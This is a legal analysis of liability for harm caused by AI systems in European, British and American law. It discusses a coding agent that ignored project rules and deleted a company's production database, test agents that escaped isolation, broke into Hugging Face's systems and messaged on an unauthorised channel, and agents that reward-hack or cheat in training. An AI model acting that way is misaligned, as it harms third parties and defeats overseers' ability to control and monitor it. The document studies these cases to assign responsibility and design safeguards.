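Sharkey qualifies the American column by noting that most states have not adopted the requirement of a reasonable alternative design in its strict form. A majority use some version of a "risk-utility" test, under which the jury weighs the design's benefits against its dangers. Under either test, a claimant who can describe a safer design has a much better chance.

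### Whether software is a product

A driverless car is a product everywhere, and the software that drives it is part of the car. A coding agent is harder to classify, because its customers buy access to a program running on someone else's computers.

The new European directive explicitly covers software. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, list AI systems among the kinds of software covered, along with software that customers use over the internet. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, so the directive doesn't cover an e-book with bad advice. It also exempts free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially.

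The British Act is less helpful because it covers "goods", and English judges have tended to treat a program on a disk as goods but to doubt whether the program alone qualifies. The driverless car's victim can avoid this problem because the car itself is goods, but a victim of Cursor, the agent that deleted PocketOS's data, would have to argue that software alone counts.

American courts have disagreed for years about what counts as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, readers became severely ill after using a guide to wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim because the book's contents were ideas and expression. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other judges had treated as products because pilots use them directly as tools. Sharkey describes a similar split over social media. One California state court ruled that a platform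 was not a product, partly because each user experiences it differently. A federal court in California examined features individually and found some of them enough like physical products for claims to proceed.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had used the company's chatbot heavily. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeal court had reviewed the ruling.

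This distinction should help people who sue over AI agents. A deleted database is the result of an action, and a court would struggle to call it the expression of an idea. Sharkey's own approach would also help. She would have courts consider whether a company has mass-produced something that exposes many people to the same danger. On that view, Cursor is a product because its maker sells essentially the same tool to everyone. PocketOS's project rules don't change that, since they were only a customer's settings. An agent that a supplier had trained on one law firm's files would look more like a service.

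The policy writer Dean Ball makes the case against this expansion in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Software companies have long disclaimed liability in their contracts, courts have mostly let them, and Ball credits this freedom with much of America's recent innovation. But he also expects that freedom to erode for AI, and points to a suit over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. The suit is weaker evidence than Ball suggests, because the federal appeals court decided only that a law protecting websites did not block it. The court did not decide whether Snap was liable.

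Congress could settle the question nationally. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim against their developers. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Dickinson's argument counts against this kind of statute, although this one would mostly extend an old general rule to AI rather than invent a special one. Even if the bill passed, a claimant would have to show that something was wrong with the product.

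### Whether an unintended goal is a defect

American claimants would like to call an unintended goal a manufacturing defect, because liability for manufacturing defects is truly strict, and careful inspection is no defence. The standard example is a bottle that departs from its design because it has a hairline crack, and explodes in a customer's hand.

The developer intended the driverless car to stop at red lights, and the car does not. Whether this is a departure from the intended design depends on what counts as the "design" of a trained system. If the design is the developer's written requirements, the car departs from them and the pedestrian wins easily. If it is the scoring rule, the car follows it very well. If it is the trained software, every car matches it exactly, because every car runs a copy.

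Courts will probably treat the unintended behavior as a design defect, because it affects the entire fleet, while manufacturing defects usually affect only a few units. Treating a departure from the written requirements as a manufacturing defect would also make companies strictly liable for almost all harmful bugs, since nearly every software error departs from what somebody wanted. That would abolish most of the Restatement's distinction between manufacturing and design defects.

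European and British courts do not need these categories. They consider what safety the public is entitled to expect, and the driverless car is an easy case because people expect cars to stop at red lights. A warning in the manual would not protect the developer, since the pedestrian never saw it and, under the European Union's recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Authorisation by a regulator would not help much either. The developer has a defence if the defect results from obeying the law, but no law required the car to run the lights.

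The developer's best reply is the car's overall record. If the fleet has half as many collisions per mile as human drivers, the developer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect more and that the public is better off with the car than without it. But this comparison leaves out the obvious alternative, which is the same car without the habit. A car can have a good overall record and still be defective, just as a car with excellent airbags can have defective brakes.

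The risk-utility test leads to the same answer. On the earlier figures, 10,000 late entries save passengers a total of about 167 hours and cause one collision, a trade few juries would accept. The pedestrian can also describe a reasonable alternative design: a separate red-light control, which would cost little and leave the car just as useful.

#### The coding agent

Public expectations of the PocketOS agent are much less settled. A customer who assigns a routine job on a test copy does not expect the agent to delete the real database. But customers also choose these agents for their ability to get around obstacles without constantly asking for help, and many programmers know that the agents sometimes do foolish things. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's highest court limited the consumer-expectation test to cases where people can judge from everyday experience how safe a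 product should be, which may not be possible for a coding agent.

Weighing risks against benefits is more promising. Cursor could require a person to confirm any command that permanently destroys data. If an agent sent five such commands a week and each confirmation took ten seconds, the confirmations would take about 43 minutes a year. PocketOS's customers lost far more than that in one morning. The check would also run outside the model, so it would have applied even though the agent misidentified the data as a test copy.

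One complication is that a program has to recognise which commands are irreversible. Another is that people who confirm things all day stop reading what they confirm. Cursor might also argue that its design was fine and Railway's was not, since Railway could have added a check on its own side. Still, a claimant could propose a concrete and fairly cheap alternative, which would strengthen the claim under this test.

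The claim is harder to make against Anthropic, which supplied the model. Under the European directive, the manufacturer of a defective component can be liable as well as the manufacturer of the finished product. But the claimant would have to show that the model itself was less safe than it should have been, and a confirmation box in Cursor's program provides little evidence about that.

### When nobody knows how to train the behaviour out

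The safer designs for the car and the coding agent both block a harmful act without removing the unintended goal. This works well if the developer can list the harmful acts in advance. A car can break traffic law in a limited number of ways, but an AI agent with a computer and an internet connection can finish a task by forbidden means in many more. OpenAI tried to block all of them at once by isolating its agents from the internet, but some agents got out.

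A claimant who wants to argue that the developer should have trained the goal out of the model will have difficulty describing how. Developers can reduce reward hacking, but none has a training method that reliably removes it from a highly capable agent. The claimant also cannot cite a competing model as proof that it can be done if every one has some tendency to take forbidden shortcuts.

Experts will then disagree over what the developer could realistically have done, including whether it should have tested for longer, given the agent fewer permissions or delayed the release. These questions concern how a careful developer behaves, and a court deciding a negligence claim would hear much the same evidence. Sharkey calls the modern design test "negligence-inflected". Hyperdimensional published a correction on this point after Ball wrote that strict liability applied to design defects as it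 does to manufacturing defects.

Product liability still differs somewhat from negligence because the court judges the product. A developer that overlooked a safer design used elsewhere in the industry may lose even if its engineers behaved reasonably. This could matter a lot when a leading laboratory uses a safer design that a small competitor missed, but it matters much less if the whole industry has the same unsolved problem.

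A claimant could go further and argue that nobody should sell such agents at all. The Restatement allows this argument, but mainly for products that are very dangerous and nearly useless, such as a toy gun that can injure a child. A coding agent is far too useful to fit easily into that category.

English law was once stricter. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood service knew that some donations carried the virus, but for much of the period it could not tell which. The High Court held that the infected blood was defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood, and that the difficulty of avoiding the infection was irrelevant. The same reasoning would make an AI developer liable for a harmful goal that no known training method could have removed.

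Later judges have been less strict. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a broken artificial hip, the High Court rejected a fixed rule and said that the ease of making a product safer could be relevant. English law has moved some way in the same direction as American law, although it has never required claimants to produce an alternative design. A developer would rely on *Wilkes* against an injured claimant who relied on the blood case.

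The new European directive is more helpful to claimants. When judging safety, courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning. According to the directive's recitals, if a company builds a product that can develop "unexpected behaviour" and this behaviour causes harm, the company should still be liable. This is the closest any text in these three legal systems comes to describing an unintended goal.

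That sentence does not settle the question, because recitals help courts interpret a directive but do not create liability alone, and a claimant must still prove a defect. The sentence also appears in a discussion of products that learn after sale, whereas the driverless car learned its habit before sale. A court could reasonably decide that this makes no difference, since the public has the same interest in a safe car either way. But the directive also requires courts to consider "all circumstances", and defendants will argue that the lack of any known remedy is one of them. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that court decisions will be needed to show when software errors justify compensation.

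### The state-of-the-art defence

A European or British producer can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. This defence seems well suited to a goal that emerged from training without anyone noticing.

Under the European Union's directive, a producer can defend itself by showing that the defect could not be discovered with the most advanced knowledge accessible, however little the company itself knew. Showing that nobody knew how to fix the defect is not enough. This defence fails for the driverless car, because a simple test at traffic lights would have revealed its habit.

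An agent's unintended goals can be much harder to find. The developer might say that nobody had seen this particular goal before and that the agent behaved well in every test. The claimant would answer that researchers have known about reward hacking for at least a decade. The High Court refused the defence for a similar reason in the blood case, because once the general risk was known, the blood service could not rely on being unable to tell which bags were infected.

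That comparison is good but imperfect, because the blood service knew exactly what the danger was, while "the agent might pursue some unintended goal" covers almost anything. The more specific the danger that a court requires the industry to have known about, the more often developers will escape liability.

The defence also depends on where the victim lives. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, so developers there will be liable even for defects nobody could have found. Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering products. States can add exclusions for specific kinds of product if they can justify them in the public interest, so a government could remove the defence for AI agents without waiting for a new directive. The British version favours producers slightly more, because it depends on what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered".

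### When the product changes after sale

Traditional product law focuses on a product's condition when it leaves the factory, so a producer is usually not responsible if someone damages a kettle later. But developers update software for years, and some systems continue to learn while people use them.

If the driverless car had stopped properly when new and an update two years later had caused the problem, the old rules would give the developer a plausible defence that the car had no defect when it was sold. The European Union's directive removes this defence for software within the manufacturer's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a company that can still change the car's software remains responsible for it. The company is also responsible if the car becomes unsafe because it failed to supply a necessary safety update. According to the recitals, the same responsibility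 covers defects that arise through machine learning.

If continuous learning or an update substantially changes an AI system, the law treats the changed system as a new product that the company put on the market that day. This restarts the usual ten-year limit on claims and could bring a system first sold in 2025 under the new rules, although lawyers will argue about which changes are large enough.

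Anyone else who substantially modifies the product outside the original developer's control and then supplies it or puts it to commercial use also becomes a manufacturer. A business that retrains a general agent for debt collection could become liable this way. Writing a few project rules, as PocketOS did, almost certainly would not be enough.

In the United States, producers can have a duty to warn customers about dangers discovered after sale. Sharkey also relies on *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), in which the Supreme Court held that manufacturers of ship equipment might have to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. Sharkey concludes that an AI developer may be responsible for dangers that customers introduce. The case gives this conclusion only limited support, because it concerned maritime law and equipment that needed the dangerous parts to work. A developer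 who supplies a general model to thousands of businesses has less reason to know what each of them will add.

### Losses that product liability leaves out

Product liability law developed to compensate injured people, and its limits still reflect this. A pedestrian injured by a defective product can claim for injuries, lost earnings and a broken phone. The European Union's directive covers the phone even if its owner also used it for work, but it covers files lost with the phone only if the owner did not use them for work at all. This last restriction is intended to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

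PocketOS would get nothing under the directive, because only natural persons can claim and PocketOS is a company. The directive also excludes data used for business, as this database was. Railway restored the data as well, and under the recitals there may be no loss to compensate if the victim gets the data back at no cost. A customer who arrived to collect a car and had to pay more for another would have no claim either, because the loss is purely financial. The British Act does not mention data, and American courts generally leave such financial losses to contract law.

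So the coding agent case falls almost entirely outside product liability, even though the damage was obvious and a cheap alternative design was available. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies selling agents under their own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. Since most agents do office work, the harm they cause is most likely to be lost money or business data.

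The usual justification is that businesses can protect themselves by contract. Hyperdimensional builds on this by proposing that AI systems negotiate terms for each use of an agent, with the developer covering more of the losses from low-risk work. In exchange, developers would be shielded from tort claims. This might suit a large customer with bargaining power, but PocketOS was a small company using a standard product, and its rental customers had no contract with Cursor or Anthropic. The proposal would have the contracts provide for outsiders too, but outsiders would not take part in the negotiation, and both parties would save money by providing less for them.

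Hugging Face could not use the directive to recover its own losses either, again because it is a company. There would also be a dispute over whether OpenAI had put the attacking agents on the market or into service, since it was testing them.

Some European politicians want a law that goes further. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI with a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, a kind of accident the new product directive already covers. Van Sparrentak's more important suggestion is to cover the testing and development of AI, which is where the Hugging Face attack began. Arba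 Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act is already a full rulebook. But the AI Act imposes safety duties and fines, and it gives victims no claim for compensation. Without new legislation, Hugging Face's most obvious claim would be that OpenAI had run its test carelessly.

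## Holding liable whoever failed to take reasonable care

To win a negligence claim, the victim must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by taking too little care, and so caused damage of a kind the law compensates. Because the claim concerns the defendant's conduct, the victim doesn't have to show that anyone sold a product or held a licence. Hugging Face could therefore try to bring a negligence claim even though the agents that broke into its systems were part of an internal test.

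### The argument for negligence

Foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding agents, can write software, give medical advice or break into a server. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan argues that a broad duty to take care suits them better than a rule designed for one kind of activity. Most scholars of AI liability favour stricter rules instead.

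Product liability generally covers only products that a business has sold or distributed, and a developer can cause serious harm before it does either. For example, poor security might let an insider steal a model, or a developer might lend one to an outside tester without vetting them. Negligence law covers both cases, as well as tests that go wrong inside the company. It can also apply to a firm that did the safety checks badly or a supplier of bad training data, although Ramakrishnan suggests that some of these companies should be liable only for gross negligence.

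Another argument for negligence is that it protects benefits the developer cannot charge for. Suppose people ask a chatbot how much of a common medicine is safe to take. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer to harm themselves, its cheapest option is to make the chatbot refuse, although most people who ask want to take the medicine safely. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unreasonable. This argument is weaker for unintended goals, because nobody benefits from a car's tendency to run red lights. A stricter rule could still discourage a developer from releasing a useful agent that occasionally does something harmful.

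Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, agrees that AI agents call for adjusting existing law rather than creating a new system. Courts already handle opaque and unreliable processes such as medical treatment, where a patient may die even if the doctor was careful. But Herbosch prefers strict liability for the developers of complex systems such as driverless cars, and sees negligence as more useful for judging deployers who knew an agent's limits and relied on it anyway. The case for negligence as the main rule for developers therefore depends mostly on Ramakrishnan's arguments.

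### Who owes a duty, and for what damage

A company whose activities create a risk of physical injury normally owes a duty of care to the people it might injure. The driverless car's developer and the ride company that deploys it both owe pedestrians this duty. The duty can extend to keeping something dangerous from getting out. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's highest court held that a laboratory with anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing the anthrax and using it to kill.

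Courts are much more reluctant to recognise a duty when the victim has lost only money. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly approved a company's accounts, and a lender that relied on them lost money. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim, partly because such claims could have no clear limit. The people who arrived to collect cars after the PocketOS deletion would face the same obstacle if they sued Cursor or Anthropic.

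Hugging Face is also in a difficult position. Ramakrishnan imagines a similar case where an agent repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything, and the company spends heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. Under American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that company can currently recover nothing. Hugging Face has a better argument because it had to rebuild the affected machines. It would have more trouble recovering the cost of forensic specialists and staff time if a court treated that cost as a separate financial loss.

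To close this gap, Ramakrishnan proposes a duty to take care not to create and release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. Many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour. They also created the agent and its tendencies, so they are more closely connected to its acts than an employer is to an employee's. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court let the victim of a banker's fraud sue the bank for careless supervision, although the loss was purely financial.

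That case helps claimants, but the court relied on evidence that the bank knew or should have known about that particular employee's behaviour. A developer's records of earlier cheating by its agents might serve as similar evidence. The proposed duty would clearly cover hacking, though a court would also have to apply the duty to agents that escaped before release. It is less clear whether the duty would cover the PocketOS deletion, because a human engineer who deleted the wrong data after a bad guess would usually be careless, not criminal.

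A deployer's duty depends more on its relationship with the victim. In Herbosch's example, a doctor who uses AI to read a scan owes the patient the same duty as any other doctor. Using an agent doesn't remove that duty or create a special one.

### How much care is reasonable

American courts often weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. The usual source for this test is *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. English judges weigh similar factors but rarely write them as a formula.

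Suppose a company runs a coding agent 50,000 times a year, and each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $2 million loss to someone else. The company should expect five such losses a year, costing $10 million. A monitoring system that costs $3 million would prevent 80% of them, saving $8 million. The company is negligent if it omits the system, and it must pay a victim whose loss the system would have prevented.

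With the monitoring in place, the expected loss is $2 million. A second measure would cost $4 million and halve that loss, saving only $1 million, so reasonable care doesn't require it. The victims therefore bear the remaining $2 million of expected loss. Strict liability would shift that loss to the company, but the company still wouldn't buy the second measure, because it would cost more than it saved.

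The result depends heavily on the estimated risk. If the chance of a loss were 1 in 100,000, monitoring would save only $800,000, less than its $3 million cost. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be $100 million. Monitoring would reduce that to $20 million, and the second measure would save another $10 million, so a careful company would need both.

This is how negligence adapts as knowledge grows. A precaution that was optional last year can become compulsory after a few near misses, without any change in the law. The same sensitivity makes verdicts hard to predict, because nobody can measure the chance that a new agent will pursue a harmful goal as precisely as these figures suggest. Jurors are also unlikely to calculate anything. Under California's standard instructions, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

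### What careful companies would do

Herbosch describes two main duties for a developer: to build reliable software and to tell deployers how to use it safely. There is no single measure of reliability. Different errors cause different amounts of harm, and a developer can always test for longer, so testing has to stop when further testing would cost more than it saved.

But a high score does not rule out an unintended goal. A careful developer of the driverless car would also check its behaviour with something without the simulator's half-second blind spot, such as a camera at a test junction. For a coding agent, a developer could set a task that cannot be completed honestly, leave a forbidden shortcut available, and see whether the agent takes it. Both checks are a small burden compared with the harm, so skipping them would be hard to defend.

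Limiting permissions is mostly the deployer's job. Herbosch argues that a deployer should choose an agent suited to the task and supervise it, and that the standard of care should rise with the deployer's knowledge of the agent's limits. PocketOS had written rules against destructive actions, which shows some care, but a rule in a text file only works if the agent follows it. Withholding keys the agent didn't need and keeping a recent backup it couldn't delete would have worked even if the agent ignored every instruction.

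Monitoring must be fast enough to prevent harm. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so reviewing logs later could not have prevented it. Only an automatic block or a required confirmation would have helped. The Hugging Face attack lasted for days, which gave OpenAI more time to notice. Its agents were exchanging messages on an unauthorised channel, yet its staff did not connect them with the attack until a week after it ended. A claimant would cite this as evidence of poor monitoring, but would still have to show what a reasonable monitoring system would have caught and when.

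Because too many warnings cause "alert fatigue", Herbosch suggests slightly relaxing the standard of care for someone who watches a system do repetitive work. That seems fair to the individual, but it is a poor excuse for the company that designed the job, since a careful company would plan for such fatigue.

Whoever monitors a system must also be able to stop it, for example by revoking an agent's access keys or taking a fleet of cars off the road. If the ride company received dozens of complaints about late signals and had no way to withdraw the cars, its monitoring would be almost useless.

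Acting on warnings may be the easiest kind of care for a court to judge. A reasonable developer that sees cheating become more frequent in training, as OpenAI did, should raise its estimate of the risk and tighten its precautions. A jury doesn't need to understand the mathematics of training to decide whether the developer did this.

Negligence liability can discourage companies from recording dangers, just as product liability can. In the United States, proof that a company knew about a danger can lead to punitive damages, which are extra payments meant to punish. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is too serious for any liability rule to solve, and wants regulators or independent experts with legal power to check that developers are investigating their risks.

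### When the behaviour itself is evidence of carelessness

Victims rarely know how a developer trained or tested a model. Many of the experts who could explain it have worked for the leading developers or depend on them for access to models. In similar cases, courts have long used a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness without direct proof if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens because someone was careless.

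Ramakrishnan would extend this to AI through a "behavioral malfunction" rule. If a model did something clearly unacceptable, the jury could find the developer negligent from that fact alone. A stronger version would require the developer to prove it had taken reasonable care. Courts could define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a crime or intentional wrong if a person did it, that violates clear public expectations of safety, or that contradicts the developer's intentions for the model.

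Defining a malfunction by the developer's intentions would cover every unintended goal, which would help the pedestrian and Hugging Face a great deal. But inferring carelessness from a malfunction makes sense only if careful developers usually avoid such behaviour. That is true of a car that runs red lights, but much less clear for a highly capable agent that cheats in an unfamiliar way. If the most careful developer's agents also do it occasionally, one incident is weak evidence that a particular developer was careless.

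A court could still apply the rule to these agents out of fairness, because the victim lacks the evidence that the developer has. It would then be moving towards strict liability. Ramakrishnan partly accepts this but notes that, under either version, a developer could persuade the jury that it had been careful.

### Whether more care would have prevented the harm

A claimant must show that the defendant's carelessness caused the damage. If a developer skipped a test and its agent later caused harm, for example, the claimant must show that the test would probably have revealed the problem, and that the developer would then have fixed it or held back the release.

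A failure to take reasonable care is easy to show for the driverless car, because no sensible developer would have ignored a failed test at a junction. In the PocketOS case, a confirmation request would probably have stopped the deletion, unless the user had approved it without reading it. Hugging Face would have to show which missing safeguard would have contained the agents, and OpenAI could reply that the agents might have found another way out.

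Courts have sometimes relaxed this requirement when the defendant was clearly careless. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor went overboard, and the crew noticed he was missing more than five hours after they had last seen him. The captain did not turn back. Nobody could show that a search would have saved the sailor, but an American appeals court still ordered full damages. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), another court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. Ramakrishnan expects courts to treat AI cases similarly, and these rulings show that they can, though not that they regularly will.

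Another weakness of the ordinary standard is that a company can omit some precautions without paying anyone, even if they cost almost nothing. In the earlier example, monitoring would have prevented 80% of the losses, so each victim would probably have escaped harm and can recover in full. But if a different precaution would have prevented only 30%, no single victim could show that it would probably have saved them.

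Some American courts avoid this result in medical cases by compensating patients for a lost chance of recovery. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) suggests doing the same for AI. The victim of a $2 million loss would receive 30% of it, or $600,000. Over many cases, the company would pay for about as much harm as its carelessness caused. English law would need to change first, because in *Gregg v Scott* (2005) the House of Lords refused to award damages for a reduced chance of surviving cancer.

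### When careful companies still leave large risks

The remaining $2 million in the example is manageable, but a more powerful system could pose a far larger risk even after its developer had done everything reasonable. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence is adequate if care cannot eliminate the danger to outsiders. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects more strongly, arguing that current science can neither predict nor prevent some harmful behaviour, and that in those cases a court cannot identify a precaution the developer failed to take.

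Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the system can itself be careless. *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug, supports this well. Pennsylvania's highest court held that a manufacturer breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. The article also cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball hit a woman outside the ground. Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. This case supports the argument less well, because the woman lost. Balls had rarely been hit out of the ground, and the judges thought the club had acted reasonably in ignoring such a small risk.

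The reply works well against a reckless release, but it does not help when a sensible release turns out badly for someone. If customers gain $25 million a year from the coding agent and outsiders lose $2 million, few courts would say that the company should have kept it off the market, which leaves the outsiders with their loss.

Weil's objection also applies to how often a company uses its system. Even with monitoring, the 50,000 runs still cost other people an average of $40 per run. A company that makes a $30 profit on a run will go ahead under a negligence rule, although the run does more harm than good if nobody else benefits. Courts seldom examine such choices, just as they would not hold a careful driver liable for taking a longer, prettier route. Ramakrishnan answers that society tolerates scenic drives but not the release of dangerous AI. That may be true of a major new model, but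 a jury is unlikely to consider whether a business should have run its coding agent 30,000 times instead of 50,000.

#### Disasters larger than the company

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence works better than strict liability when a disaster could bankrupt the company. In one of the article's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion in damage and can choose among three levels of safety. The table shows the cost of each level plus the expected loss.

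| Safety level | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total for the company under strict liability | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Comprehensive safety is best for society. Under strict liability, however, the basic level is best for the company, because it cannot lose more than its $5 billion, however great the damage. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care pays no damages and keeps its assets, which gives it a reason to go beyond the basic level.

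On these figures, the argument is only partly right. If courts accept the advanced level as reasonable care, the company will choose it, because $50 million is less than the $60 million it would expect to lose with the basic level. If courts demand comprehensive safety, complying costs $200 million. A purely self-interested company would then return to the basic level and risk bankruptcy. Its managers might still choose a safer level out of conscience or fear for their reputations, but the threat of being sued would not be enough to make them do so.

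Herbosch accepts much of the objection. If a developer who took reasonable care pays nothing, the victim bears the whole cost of a technology that may benefit everyone else. Herbosch would rather spread some of this cost across society through compulsory insurance or public subsidies. This answer serves victims better than Ramakrishnan's, but it requires legislation, whereas courts can develop negligence law on their own.

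### Setting a standard for a young industry

Judges often compare a defendant with others in the same business. They can measure a surgeon's conduct against decades of practice, but only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and their methods change within months. A precaution might go from unused to standard between an accident and the trial, but the court must judge the company by what was reasonable when the accident happened.

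A court can decide what reasonable care requires even when there is no established practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Judge Hand held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI developer therefore cannot defend itself merely by showing that its competitors were equally careless. However, the radios were cheap and obviously useful, while experts disagree much more about which methods make an AI agent safe.

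Written commitments may help, because a court could compare a company's conduct with its own procedures. California and New York now require large developers to publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risks. The comparison would work well against a company that ignored its procedures, but less well against one that promised very little. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures go further after a catastrophe and penalise a developer that omitted a specific precaution, if a comparable company used that precaution and it might have prevented the harm.

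Standards should also rise as the technology improves. Herbosch points out that an AI system that matches human performance may not be good enough if much better systems are available. Offering a weaker product than a competitor's is not automatically negligent, since it may be cheaper or suit an easier task. But a deployer might be careless to use it where a safer one was affordable.

### The European proposal to make fault easier to prove

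The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have kept fault as the basis of liability and helped victims prove their cases. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that the defendant had breached a relevant duty of care and that the AI system's output had caused the damage, a court could often have presumed that the breach had led to the output. The defendant could have rebutted this presumption.

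The pedestrian would still have had to prove that the car's developer tested it carelessly and that running the light caused the collision. But the court could have presumed that the careless testing led the car to run the light. Herbosch adds that shifting the burden of proof this way would have encouraged companies to keep detailed logs, because without them they would struggle to defend themselves.

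In February 2025, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the European Parliament and national governments, which had been considering the proposal for more than two years. Critics had argued that the new product liability rules and the AI Act made it unnecessary, but Axel Voss, the German member leading the Parliament's work on it, opposed the withdrawal. In its brief explanation, the Commission left open the possibility of another proposal and did not claim that victims could already prove fault easily.

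Even if the directive had passed, it would not have helped the people who bear the remaining $2 million loss in the coding agent example, because it would have made carelessness easier to prove and that company had been careful.

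## Making a company answer for whatever its agent does

In the coding agent example, a careful company leaves outsiders with $2 million a year in losses, and they can recover none of it by suing for negligence. They would have a claim if the company had to answer for whatever its agent did, even if no one had been careless and the product was not defective.

The case for such a rule is that the companies that profit from an agent's independence should pay for the harm it causes. Customers pay for an AI agent because it can work for hours without a person watching it, and the developer and deployer profit from that. When the agent pursues an unintended goal, the loss may fall on someone who had no share in the profit, such as Hugging Face, which gained nothing from OpenAI's test. Making the companies pay turns such accidents into a cost of doing business, like electricity or wages.

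The rule would also spare victims from having to explain an agent's reasoning. To win a negligence claim, Hugging Face has to identify a safeguard that OpenAI should have had. If it did not have to prove fault or a defect, it would need to show only whose agents were involved, what they did and what damage resulted, and not why they believed that the scorer would check their methods.

Perhaps the best argument is a comparison with human staff. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that a company must already answer for its human writers and the people who sign contracts in its name. If it could avoid this responsibility by using AI, it would have a legal reason to replace people with software, on top of any savings in wages. This argument doesn't depend on predictions about how dangerous AI will become.

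But a company can't be made to pay for every harm its agent causes. An agent that finds a cheaper supplier harms the old supplier, and nobody thinks the old supplier should be able to sue. A rule that doesn't require fault or a defect therefore needs another way to separate wrongful harm from ordinary competition and bad luck. The law on employees, dangerous activities and animals offers three possible ways.

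### The agent as an employee

If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, vicarious liability lets the cyclist sue the delivery company without showing that it chose, trained or supervised the driver badly. English courts apply a two-part test, which the Supreme Court restated in *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023). The wrongdoer must be an employee of the defendant or in a similar relationship with it, and the wrong must be connected closely enough with the work that a court can fairly treat it as part of the job.

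An employer can be liable even for an act it has forbidden. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had given its drivers written orders not to race or obstruct other buses. One driver pulled across a rival's bus and overturned it, and the company was liable because a jury could find that he was trying to win passengers for his employer. The driver had something like an unintended goal, since he was pursuing the company's aim by a method it had banned.

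This law is harder to apply to an AI agent, which has no legal personality and so cannot commit a legal wrong for an employer to answer for. A court or legislature could get around this by treating the agent's conduct as if a human employee had done it, much as the Automated Vehicles Act does for traffic offences. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin similarly propose measuring an AI system's conduct against objective standards and holding the people and companies behind it responsible.

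Schneier cites a case against Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline then refused to give. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal ruled against the airline. The ruling helps claimants, but it is a weak precedent for vicarious liability because it came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, which cannot bind other courts. The tribunal also found that Air Canada had itself failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy, so the ruling did not rest only on the chatbot's conduct.

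A German court went further in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries and described them as an expression of Google's own business activities. But a court that treats published text as a company's own words might not take the same view of an agent's decision to delete a database.

#### When an employee acts for private ends

An employer is not liable when an employee acts wholly for his own purposes, which an English judge in 1834 called going on "a frolic of his own". In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an internal auditor had access to payroll data on almost 100,000 colleagues as part of his job. He resented a disciplinary warning and published the data online. The Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta rather than the supermarket's business.

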